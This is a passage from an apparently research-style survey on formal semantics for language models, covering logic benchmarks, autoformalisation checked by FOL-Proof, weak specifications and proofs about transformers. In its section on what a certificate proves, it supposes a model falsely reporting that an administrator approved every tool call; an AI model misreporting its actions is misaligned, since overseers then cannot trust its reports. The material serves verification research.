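| Llama-3.2, 1B | 68.7 | 52.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 50.0 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 82.8 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 64.1 | 56.4 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 12.6 |

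The twelve models passed the negation test between 15.9% and 23.1% of the time. A model that put each probability above or below one half at random would pass half the time. In about four cases out of five, these models put a word's probability on the same side of one half whether or not the sentence contained "not". This would happen if the topic influenced the prediction more than the negation did, or if "dog" was an unlikely next word in both sentences because people more often continue with an adjective.

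The low scores for negation don't depend on the exact correction to the probabilities. With two alternative corrections, the pass rates were between 8.5% and 20.9%. The correction matters more for spatial exclusivity, where the largest Gemma model's pass rate rose from 23.8% to 44.4% with one alternative and to 59.4% with the other.

The most surprising result is that larger models did worse on forward implication. Gemma-3's score fell from 79.7% to 45.2%, and the other two families also declined. For comparison, two probabilities picked at random would pass about 60% of the time.

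Some of the passes were incoherent because the model did not give the conclusion the higher probability, as with 0.3 and 0.2. In a further analysis, which gives slightly lower pass rates, the smallest Gemma model passed on 75.4% of the items but gave the conclusion the higher probability on only 64.7%. For the largest model, the figures were 38.3% and 30.1%. Roughly a seventh of the smallest model's passes and a fifth of the largest model's were therefore incoherent.

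### Preferring the more informative word

One could conclude that larger models have a worse grasp of what follows from what. Richardson and colleagues warn against this, and one of their own examples suggests another explanation. *Ctenocephalides felis* is the scientific name of the cat flea. After "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", the smallest and largest Gemma models gave these adjusted probabilities:

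| Model | "flea" | "insect" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 12B | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The small model passes easily and the large one fails badly, but the large one seems to have learned more, since it has connected the Latin name with fleas. A Gricean speaker who knows that an animal is a flea will normally say "flea", because "insect" is less informative. The large model's 0.03 may therefore show only that "insect" is an unlikely word here, not that the model treats the animal as something other than an insect.

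Adjusting the probabilities doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a speaker continues the sentence with "flea" 90% of the time and with "insect" 10% of the time. The effective number of alternatives is then about 1.4, and the adjusted probabilities are 0.93 and 0.13. The score is about 0.2, so the speaker would fail even if she knew that fleas are insects.

The transitivity items provide some evidence for this explanation. They include the general link, such as "Every dog is a mammal", and the conclusion, such as "A Golden Retriever is a mammal", as separate predictions. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the average probability of the general link rose from 0.64 to 0.72, while that of the conclusion fell from 0.64 to 0.40. If larger models were losing the information that dogs are mammals, the probability of the general link should have fallen too. In the other two families, it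 stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 as the conclusion became less probable.

ModelLog therefore clearly shows whether a model's word preferences obey a logical rule. But those preferences may break the rule for reasons unrelated to what the sentences mean, so a failure doesn't refute the proposal that "dog" and "mammal" have their usual denotations. The models are also small, and their developers hadn't trained them to answer questions. The lack of such training matters especially for negation, because in Laubrock's experiments several base models didn't use information about negated statements that their assistant versions used.

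### Asking for the probabilities

A tester can avoid the competition between words by asking a model how probable a statement is. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven current models, using the law of total probability. Suppose a news source makes a claim, and a model says that the source is careful with probability 0.6. It also says that the claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The probability of the claim should then be

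0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

If the model answers 0.8 when asked about the claim directly, its answers are incoherent by ten percentage points. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The models had to judge from the source's track record whether it was careful.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points over 90 items. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap that would be about nine points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, to distinguish real incoherence from sensitivity to wording. The gaps for Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained substantial across wordings.

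The gaps were close to zero on artificial items that stated every number. For some models, they were largest on items that described the evidence only in words and asked about several linked claims. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. This correlation is partly automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But it also makes the test useful when nobody knows the right answer.

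The study is small, and its questions differ too much from ModelLog's for a direct comparison, but it shows that the best current models can give coherent probabilities when asked. It is weaker evidence about what their sentences mean. These models reason step by step before answering, and a system that has learned to apply the formulas of probability theory will produce coherent numbers whatever the statements are about. Truth directions have a similar limitation, since a probe's verdicts can be coherent but false.

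Another way to test meaning is to check which inferences a word allows. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) studied "probably", "might" and "must". "Savir is probably going to be at the party" entails that he might be there. But "probably A" and "probably B" don't together entail "probably A and B". If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is only 0.36.

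Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions of this kind. A model that always answers yes can get a respectable average, so they measured accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, and used the lower figure as the model's score. A model that always answers yes then scores zero. Only nine models beat random guessing, and most showed a fixed preference for one of the two answers. Changing the form of a negation, as from "Is it incorrect that" to "Is it not correct that", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

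One of the fifteen question templates wrongly counts this inference as valid: "if Savir goes, Ashwin goes" is probable, so Ashwin is at least as likely to go as Savir. Suppose Savir goes to 80% of parties, and Ashwin goes to 60% of those and to no others. The conditional is probable, but Ashwin goes to only 48% of all parties. One bad template can't account for a general preference for yes or no. A bigger limitation is that Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so they measured the models' immediate answers and not how well the models can work out what "probably" implies.

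### Putting the semantics in the prompt

In all these tests, words have their ordinary meanings, as they did many times in the model's training data. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether a model can follow a new semantics described in its prompt. Jin and Rinard also changed what commands mean, but only for the probes, without describing the change to the model.

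The programs are in a small language similar to C. Each prompt contains the grammar, a complete operational semantics and a program, and the model has to give the final values of the variables. There are three versions of the semantics:

- *Usual*: every symbol has its ordinary meaning.
- *Swapped*: familiar operators exchange meanings, so + subtracts and − adds. Under these rules, 2 + 2 is 0.
- *New symbols*: characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and only the rules explain them.

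Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked whether the models could read the notation. Most matched rules with English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could understand a single rule. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the eleven models then got the final values right. The short programs have a median of 19 lines, and the long, automatically generated ones have a median of 794.

| Model | Programs | No rules given | Usual | Swapped | New symbols |
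|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, prompted to reason in steps | Short | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | Short | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Short | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long | 57 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Long | 73 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

Comparing the last two columns is a better test of whether a model fell back on the familiar meanings than low accuracy alone, which might only mean that the model lost its place in the program. Both versions require the model to look up unfamiliar rules, but only the swapped one requires it to ignore what it has learned about the symbols. On the short programs, swapping lowered most models' accuracy far more than the other change did.

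The way the rules are written also affects the scores. Those in the table come from prompts that break execution into very small steps. With a coarser set of rules, QwQ got 71% of the short swapped programs right instead of 7%.

A model can also reach the right result without applying the rules in the right order. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for the whole trace, with every rule and every intermediate state, seven of the eleven models never got one completely right. Gemini-2.5-pro did best, with 35% of its traces completely right. On short programs, the model's answers usually matched the program's denotation as a function from starting states to results, but seldom matched the program's denotation as a trace.

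*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tests open models with up to 32 billion parameters on an easier task, in which the model only has to predict whether a program runs without error and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. On short programs, the median loss of accuracy was 19 percentage points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols, which looks like the reverse of the first result.

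The choice of errors probably explains this. The programs come in six equally common kinds: valid ones, and ones with a misplaced `break`, a misplaced `continue`, an undeclared variable, a division by zero or a modulo by zero. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning changes in the swapped version. A model that ignored the new meanings could still be right about the other five kinds, or 83% of the programs. The models that scored at least 97% under the usual rules scored between 71% and 81% under the swapped ones, about what one would expect if they hardly used the new meanings. New symbols, by contrast, also hide the words `break` and `continue`.

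No one appears to have published results for the frontier models of 2026 on either benchmark. All eleven models in the first study date from 2024 or 2025, and the best of them already handled swapped operators almost perfectly in short programs, so newer models probably do better on long ones. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tests three somewhat newer models on logic puzzles that redefine familiar notation. One puzzle defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B". ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the normal meaning anyway, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition. But Claude rejected another puzzle's definition of a NAND gate because it was nonstandard. The benchmark has only thirty puzzles, so these results are just examples of the problem.

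Definitions in a prompt do have some effect. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" after "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%, and lowered that of "mouse" from 18% to 2%. But someone who writes a semantics for a model can't assume the model will follow it, especially if it gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. They should use a new symbol where they can, and include test cases in which the new and familiar meanings lead to different answers.

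## Translating model output into logic and checking the translation

People can translate a model's sentences into a formal language and use a *solver*, a program that works out their consequences, instead of relying on the model's own inferences. This is probably the most common practical use of formal semantics with language models. The translator is usually a language model too, and researchers call this task *autoformalisation*.

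A common target is *first-order logic*, which has names for things, symbols for properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). To decide whether a conclusion follows from premises, the solver searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it proves that none exists, the conclusion follows.

The solver checks only the formulas, so its result can't be more reliable than the translation. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and verifying what AI agents do and call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a planning language had the right meaning. They give the evidence for seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so such figures may change a lot.

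### Two readings of one sentence

An AI system that sends emails or deletes files does so through *tool calls*, requests that the software around the model carries out. Suppose a model reports, "Every tool call was approved by an administrator." The sentence has two readings, like "Every man loves a woman":

```
Each:  ∀c (Call(c) → ∃a (Admin(a) ∧ Approved(a, c)))
Same:  ∃a (Admin(a) ∧ ∀c (Call(c) → Approved(a, c)))
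```

On the first reading, each call had an administrator who approved it, while on the second, a single administrator approved them all. Linguists call this *scope ambiguity* because the readings differ in which quantifier is in the scope of the other.

Same entails Each, because an administrator who approved every call also approved each one. But Each doesn't entail Same. If one administrator, Ann, approved only the first of two calls and another, Ben, approved only the second, Each is true and Same is false.

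How the formula is used determines which mistake is dangerous. If the sentence is a premise and the writer meant Each, a solver given Same will prove that one person approved both calls, which may be false. If the sentence is a rule for a log and the writer meant Same, a solver given Each will accept a log that breaks the rule. When one reading entails the other, a cautious user can choose the weaker one for a premise and the stronger one for a rule, though she will miss some valid conclusions and get some false alarms.

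### Choosing the vocabulary

A translator also has to choose the symbols. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, point out, much as Lewis did about Markerese, that nothing in a formula determines what its symbols mean. They therefore define a translation relative to an *ontology*, which has three parts:

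- a list of symbols
- a label for each symbol that gives its intended meaning in ordinary language
- background assumptions, such as that no cube is a tetrahedron

The choice of symbols limits what anyone can infer from a translation. "Every student passed some exam" could become ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)), but this formula has no variable for exams, so it can't be combined with information about a particular exam. Similarly, a translator could use a single symbol ApprovedByAdmin(c) for the tool calls. This would hide the scope ambiguity, because Same can't be written without a variable for administrators.

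Two correct translations can therefore differ because they use different vocabularies. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the translator a labelled vocabulary in advance and then testing only whether its formula is logically equivalent to the correct one. This test still requires obtaining a correct formula for comparison.

### How FOL-Proof checks a formula

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, obtain formulas for comparison from a grammar of English, without a language model. Their system receives an English sentence and a model's candidate formula, and proceeds as follows:

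1. It checks that the candidate is well formed. A formula with an unbound variable fails at this step.
2. It parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a broad grammar that linguists wrote by hand. Some sentences get several analyses. In "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", the telescope may go with the seeing or with the teacher.
3. Each analysis leaves the order of the quantifiers open, so a second program lists the orders that the analysis allows.
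4. An *adapter*, which is a set of fixed rules, turns each result into a formula. "Every student saw a teacher" yields two formulas with the same structures as Each and Same. If the adapter has no rule for a construction, that reading gets no formula.
5. The system matches the candidate's symbols with those in the derived formula, so that "Saw" and "see" count as the same relation. It doesn't match synonyms.
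6. A solver called Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. If it proves that there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

FOL-Proof *certifies* the candidate if at least one derived formula is equivalent to it. It *rejects* the candidate if it has searched all the parses and quantifier orders and found no equivalent formula. Otherwise it *abstains*, for example because Z3 ran out of time or the sentence had too many parses. If the adapter covers the sentence about tool calls, FOL-Proof will certify both Each and Same. It will reject the typical mistranslation ∀c (Call(c) ∧ ∃a (Admin(a) ∧ Approved(a, c))), which is true only if everything is a tool call.

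FOL-Proof can reject a correct formula when the adapter handles only some analyses of a sentence. It skips the analyses the adapter can't handle and may reject the candidate on the basis of the rest, even if the candidate expresses one of the skipped readings. Clark and Katz are therefore not quite right to present the system as avoiding false rejections by abstaining when a construction is unsupported.

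The adapter also needs separate rules for each benchmark. RuleTaker, for instance, treats "the cat" as a name, while PrOntoQA treats "cat" as a property. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write these rules, but the system reaches its verdicts without one. Anyone who moves the system to a new subject will have to write and test new rules.

### Accuracy and coverage

Three of the four benchmarks, ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, contain short, regular English sentences and questions about what follows from them. Clark and Katz built the fourth, LongFaithCheck, from 2,000 pairs, each containing a longer sentence and a formula. Half of the formulas are correct and half contain one deliberate error, such as a missing negation or a reversed implication.

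FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every wrong one in LongFaithCheck. It also scored perfectly on a mix of correct ProofWriter formulas and ones with deliberate errors, but Clark and Katz apparently drew the correct formulas from those that FOL-Proof had already certified, which guaranteed that it would accept them. When they gave it all 8,049 of ProofWriter's reference translations, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest.

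They then used translations by three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. FOL-Proof's verdicts agreed with the benchmark's at least 99.7% of the time on each of the four benchmarks. The ProofWriter figure covers only the 4,602 items whose English the system supports.

The most informative test used the certificates to answer questions. The models translated the premises and the question, and a deterministic program worked out the answer. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of questions answered, followed by the percentage of those answers that were correct.

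| Formulas used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable translation, unchecked | 89.8 / 85.2 | 96.5 / 88.4 | 51.9 / 98.6 |
| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 89.8 / 88.0 | 96.6 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100.0 |
| Certified only | 25.5 / 100.0 | 70.2 / 100.0 | 56.7 / 100.0 |

When only certified formulas were used, every answer was correct, but three quarters of the ProofWriter questions got no answer. One uncertified sentence blocks a whole problem, so coverage falls quickly as problems get longer. If each sentence has a 95% chance of certification, independently of the others, a problem with twenty sentences has a 36% chance of being fully certified.

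FOL-Proof did more than select easy questions. The unchecked translations gave wrong answers to 372 of the 5,116 ProofWriter questions that it accepted, and to 1,287 of the 13,333 RuleTaker questions that both methods answered.

In the second row, falling back on unchecked translations restores the coverage and does not reduce accuracy on PrOntoQA. On ProofWriter, however, it is only about three percentage points more accurate than not checking at all. A user also has no guarantee for any answer that depends on an unchecked formula.

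Coverage would probably be much lower for ordinary prose. The default adapter does not handle words like "must" and "may", most relative clauses, or pronouns that refer back to earlier sentences, and it does not fully handle time. A natural rule to check, such as "The agent must not delete a file before the user has confirmed it", runs into at least two of these limitations.

### Repairing rejected formulas

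Clark and Katz also tested whether a model could correct its mistakes. They took 500 LongFaithCheck translations that FOL-Proof had rejected and allowed up to three new attempts at each. When the feedback was only that the formula had failed, 4.8% of cases ended with a certified formula. A short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing the complete formulas of the closest readings raised it to 62.6%.

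The last figure is weak evidence of the model's ability to repair a translation, since the prompt contained the answer. It is more striking that over a third of the cases still failed. This kind of help also risks certifying a reading the writer didn't intend, because FOL-Proof chooses which readings to show by how closely they resemble the rejected formula, not by how likely the writer was to mean them.

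### Judges, round trips and reference formulas

Most other ways of checking a translation use a language model. Clark and Katz compared three of them with FOL-Proof on formulas with deliberate errors. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the percentage of correct formulas accepted and the second is the percentage of wrong ones rejected.

| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
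|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen as judge | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Formula to English and back to a formula | 90.3 / 22.0 | 94.2 / 16.0 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Formula to English, compared with the original sentence | 53.0 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 68.4 |

A judge sees the sentence and the formula and decides whether they match. Qwen did this well on short sentences but accepted half of the wrong formulas for long ones, so a judge's approval doesn't guarantee that a formula is correct. Stronger judges should do better than Qwen, which is a small model from 2024. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found that Gemma 4 31B objected to only about 3% of the correct formulas in one dataset. They propose using such a judge to decide which formulas people should check first. By following its objections, reviewers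 could make 90% of a dataset correct after checking fewer than 20% of the items, compared with over 76% without guidance.

The method in the third row translates a formula into English and back, then tests whether the result is equivalent to the original formula. Its rejection rates are low on the first two benchmarks because it doesn't compare the formula with the original sentence. A wrong formula passes if the model translates it accurately both ways. On LongFaithCheck, the models seem to have lost so much in translation that almost no formula passed, right or wrong.

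Comparing the reconstructed English with the original sentence, as in the last row, is a more sensible test. It still can't detect the wrong choice between Each and Same, because a model could reasonably translate both back into the original sentence, "Every tool call was approved by an administrator". Clark and Katz adapted these methods from other researchers' work and didn't reproduce them exactly, so the original systems may perform better.

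Comparing a translation with a reference formula avoids relying on a model's judgement, but the reference can be wrong. In a study by Brunello and colleagues, two reviewers trained in logic checked the formulas for 275 sentences from FOLIO, a dataset written by experts, and 100 from MALLS, which GPT-4 generated. They found that 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas were wrong. Correcting the FOLIO formulas raised Gemma's measured accuracy on that dataset from 50.9% to 74.2%, so a large part of the model's apparent error came from the dataset.

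A test with a single reference translation can mark a legitimate translation as wrong, even when the reference is correct, because some sentences have more than one legitimate translation. The reviewers counted a sentence as ambiguous when, with the vocabulary fixed, more than one non-equivalent formula was defensible. They found 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences ambiguous. (Clark and Katz cite the audit for a figure of "up to 48%".) These rates can't be generalised to English as a whole, because both samples are small and one consists of machine-written sentences. What counts as defensible is also partly a matter of judgement, and the two reviewers initially disagreed on 10.2% of the FOLIO items and 13% of the MALLS items. But the rates are high enough that single-reference tests will often make this error.

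Some researchers avoid reference formulas by checking only whether the translations give the right answer to a question about entailment. But wrong formulas can also give the right answer, as Brunello and colleagues explain in their survey. For example, Each and Same both imply that Ann's call had some approval, so either formula gives the right answer when an argument needs only that fact.

### What a certificate proves

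A certificate from FOL-Proof proves that the candidate formula is equivalent to one of the formulas that the grammar and the adapter derived from the sentence. Clark and Katz acknowledge that one must also assume every derived formula is legitimate to conclude that the candidate matches a legitimate reading.

The certificate doesn't show that the sentence is true. If a model falsely reports that an administrator approved every call, FOL-Proof can certify the translation, and a solver will derive from it that an administrator approved the second call. The conclusion is false even though both programs worked correctly. Someone still has to compare the report with the log to find the error.

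The certificate also doesn't show that the writer intended this reading. FOL-Proof accepted 52 model translations that disagreed with the reference formulas, all of which matched readings the grammar allows. In five cases, a sentence of the form "Some A sees every B" got a reading on which different As may see different Bs, which English does allow. In another five, a sentence like "Some call was not approved" became "No call was approved". In the remaining 42, a sentence like "Calls are not public" became "Not all calls are public". Clark and Katz note that counting all 52 as genuine ambiguities raises the system's accuracy on the two benchmarks to 100%, but they concede that speakers wouldn't normally intend the readings in the last two groups. Someone who uses the formula to check a log will care about what the writer meant, so at least 47 of the 52 are errors for that purpose.

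It is disputed whether a model has intentions that could settle the reading, but the author of a rule is often a person who can answer questions. When two formulas aren't equivalent, the solver Z3 can help find the right question by producing a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. The author can judge this situation without knowing any logic. For example, they could be asked, "Ann approved the first call and Ben approved the second. Does this comply with the rule?" Brunello and colleagues describe work in which Ryu and colleagues give such situations to a language model and let it choose between the formulas. Asking the author would be safer, at least when the answer matters.

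### Specifications that are valid but too weak

A formula can match the intended reading and still be too weak for its purpose. Suppose a company adopts the sentence about tool calls as a rule, and everyone agrees on the reading Each. A log would satisfy the formula even if it showed that an administrator approved every call the day after it ran, because the formula doesn't mention time.

A log with no tool calls also satisfies it. Engineers call this kind of success *vacuous*. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), Beer and colleagues found in hardware verification at IBM that typically about 20% of formulas were vacuously true when engineers first ran the checks. They said this always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

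Weakness is easier to measure in program specifications, which usually state a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the input and output together. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, consider the set of outputs that a specification S allows for an input x:

A_S(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

They call S *strong* if this set has exactly one member for every permitted input, and *weak* if it has more than one for some permitted input. In one of their examples, a program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification.

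To prove that a specification is strong, they ask a verifier to show that two results for the same input must be equal, using only the specification, not the program's code. To prove that a specification is weak, they supply a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs differ. They applied this to 3,910 programs from two benchmarks, all of which had passed verification, and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. In one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in files with a single program were weak.

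These figures aren't defect rates, because some specifications should allow several outputs. A rule about approvals, for instance, has to permit many sequences of tool calls. The ladder's specification is clearly defective, though, and the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, had the same kind of defect. It didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty program still passed verification.

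In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on writing specifications for 164 short programming problems. To pass, a specification had to provably accept all the correct input-output pairs, an average of about 756 per problem, and not provably accept any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%.

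This result doesn't show that models write weak (overly permissive) specifications, because every specification that passed the tests with correct pairs also passed the tests with wrong ones. The failures came before the tests with wrong pairs. About 22% of Gemini's specifications didn't compile, and others may have been correct but too hard for the prover, which was also Gemini. It verified only 30.5% of the specifications that human experts had written for the same problems. The tests with wrong pairs were lenient, though, because the prover attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the pair.

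Some systems now check for weak specifications after verification. *SpecAgent* (2026) looks for output conditions that leave something out and for input conditions so strict that they exclude cases the program should handle. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a specification of eligibility rules and another writes a program to satisfy it. The researchers alter the rules slightly and test whether the specification distinguishes the altered versions from the original. They also search for programs that pass just by calling the specification's own definition of eligibility.

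Someone with a single rule can do much the same by hand, by writing a few logs that should fail and checking that the formula is false of each. For the rule about tool calls, she might write one log in which nobody approved the call, one in which only an ordinary user approved it, and one in which an administrator approved it too late. The formula is false of the first two logs but true of the third, so she needs to add a condition about time.

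## Proving properties of the network and of the text it generates

A specification is followed by the task of showing that the system meets it. For an ordinary program, a verifier works from the code. A language model has no such readable code, but it is still a mathematical function, so researchers can try to prove properties of it. They have proved which patterns classes of networks can recognise, how accurate one particular network is, and how likely a model is to generate certain texts.

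### Matching networks to logics

Each layer of a transformer combines vectors from different positions in the text by *attention*. For each position, the network computes weights that add up to one across the positions available to that position, and uses them to average the vectors there. To compare transformers with logic, theorists have them output yes or no for each string of symbols and study which sets of strings they can recognize.

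Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, study networks that compute with slightly more digits as the text gets longer. They proved that for every such network there is an equivalent formula of *first-order logic with majority*. The variables of this logic stand for positions in the string, and besides ∀ and ∃ it has a quantifier M, "for at least half of the positions". One of their examples is:

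```
Mi. a(i)  ∧  Mj. b(j)  ∧  ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)
```

At least half of the symbols are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a. The formula therefore accepts strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

| String | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| aaaabbbb | Yes | Four of each, in the right order |
| aaabbbbb | No | Only three of the eight symbols are a's |
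| baaaabbb | No | A b comes before an a |

The theorem shows that every network of this kind has an equivalent formula, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many formulas have no equivalent network. The theorem also covers only a single run of the network. Their proof fails if the network appends its output to its input and runs again, as a language model does when it generates text.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved a result that works in both directions, for a more idealised network. Each position gives all its attention to a single other position, and the network has no information about position numbers. These networks recognise exactly the sets of strings that *linear temporal logic* can define. A formula of this logic describes one position by what comes before and after it. For example,

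```
#  ∧  (b since #)
```

is true at the last position of a string if that position holds # and there have been only b's since an earlier #. It accepts a#bb# and rejects #ba#. The logic can also define the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, but it can't define the strings that consist of an even number of a's.

Real transformers spread their attention over many positions. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, allow for this, keep the number of digits fixed and again leave out position numbers. Their networks match a smaller temporal logic, whose only temporal operator means "at some earlier position". This logic can define the strings that contain an a, but not the strings that end in a. Li and Cotterell prove that it covers exactly the patterns that a simple machine, reading one symbol at a time, can recognise without ever returning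 to a state it has left. To check for an a, the machine moves once from "none yet" to "found". To check whether the string ends in a, it has to move back whenever a b follows an a.

They then trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of the five patterns the logic can express, at least one of fifteen training runs got every test string right. For the seven patterns it can't express, the best scores ranged from 52.1% to 90.0%. These results agree well with the theory, but they don't mean that training reliably finds a solution when one exists, since the average score on one of the five learnable patterns was only 88.8%.

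Merrill and Sabharwal think it is too restrictive to assume a fixed number of digits. When attention is spread evenly over a long text, each position's share rounds to zero if there are too few digits, but ordinary 16-bit numbers allow even attention over about 67 million positions. Li and Cotterell's test strings were well within this kind of limit, yet their networks failed just where the stricter theory predicts. Perhaps training doesn't find the solutions that the extra digits make possible.

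These limits apply to a single network that must handle strings of any length. Even the weakest of these logics can define any finite set of strings, so no pattern is impossible in principle for a model with a maximum text length.

The formulas have truth conditions, but these are conditions on strings, so the formulas describe which strings a network can recognise, not what its sentences are about. Merrill and Sabharwal's example denotes the set {ab, aabb, aaabbb, …}, not a set of possible worlds. If somebody found a formula for a model that judges whether sentences about John's cats are true, the formula might require "two" to come before "cats", but nothing in it would refer to John or to any cat.

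### A proof about particular weights

A theorem about a class of networks also doesn't establish whether a particular trained network performs its task correctly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of individual networks. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

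There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. To find shorter proofs, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. The networks attend much more to larger numbers, and they copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 20 gets roughly 40 times as much as a 17.

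This explanation lets a proof cover many inputs at once. In the input 10, 20, 5, 7, the largest number is 20 and the last is 7. Simpler inputs can be made by keeping the 20 and the final 7 and filling the other two places with at most one other number from the original, as in 10, 20, 10, 7 and 5, 20, 5, 7. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the network answers 20 for all such inputs, it also answers 20 for the original. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs group the small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

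| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Simpler inputs only | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Small numbers grouped as well | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks. The accuracy falls because every input left unsettled by the proof counts as a mistake.

The saving in computation is impressive, but it's not clear who would need the result. Testing a few thousand random inputs would estimate average accuracy, and get much closer to 99.92% than the proofs that use less computation. A proof would be more valuable for ruling out rare failures, but a bound of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong.

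Compact proofs may be more useful for judging explanations of a network, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. A researcher can try to turn a claim about how a network works into a proof. If the claim leaves out something important, the bound will be weak or the proof long. In the experiments, some proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, and the bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to true. Such a proof is a stricter test than training a probe because it has to account for the network's answers as well as its internal states.

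### Attempts on larger networks

This is hard to do for a language model because people have had to write each proof by hand and because small errors add up. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation, in a network with only one layer. The individual errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the largest total they could produce. That total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

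*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the first obstacle. A *crosscoder* is a second network trained to describe a model's internal states, at many layers at once, as sums of a few features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so that researchers don't have to write a new proof by hand for each model. They tried the recipe on a model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times the size of the networks above. They got a meaningful bound within a single type of layer but none for the whole model.

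The recipe works best when one feature accounts for most of the input to each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for about 30% of that input. Penalising overlap during training raised this to 80% and increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only about 20%. The missing part of the proof is then smaller, but still much too large.

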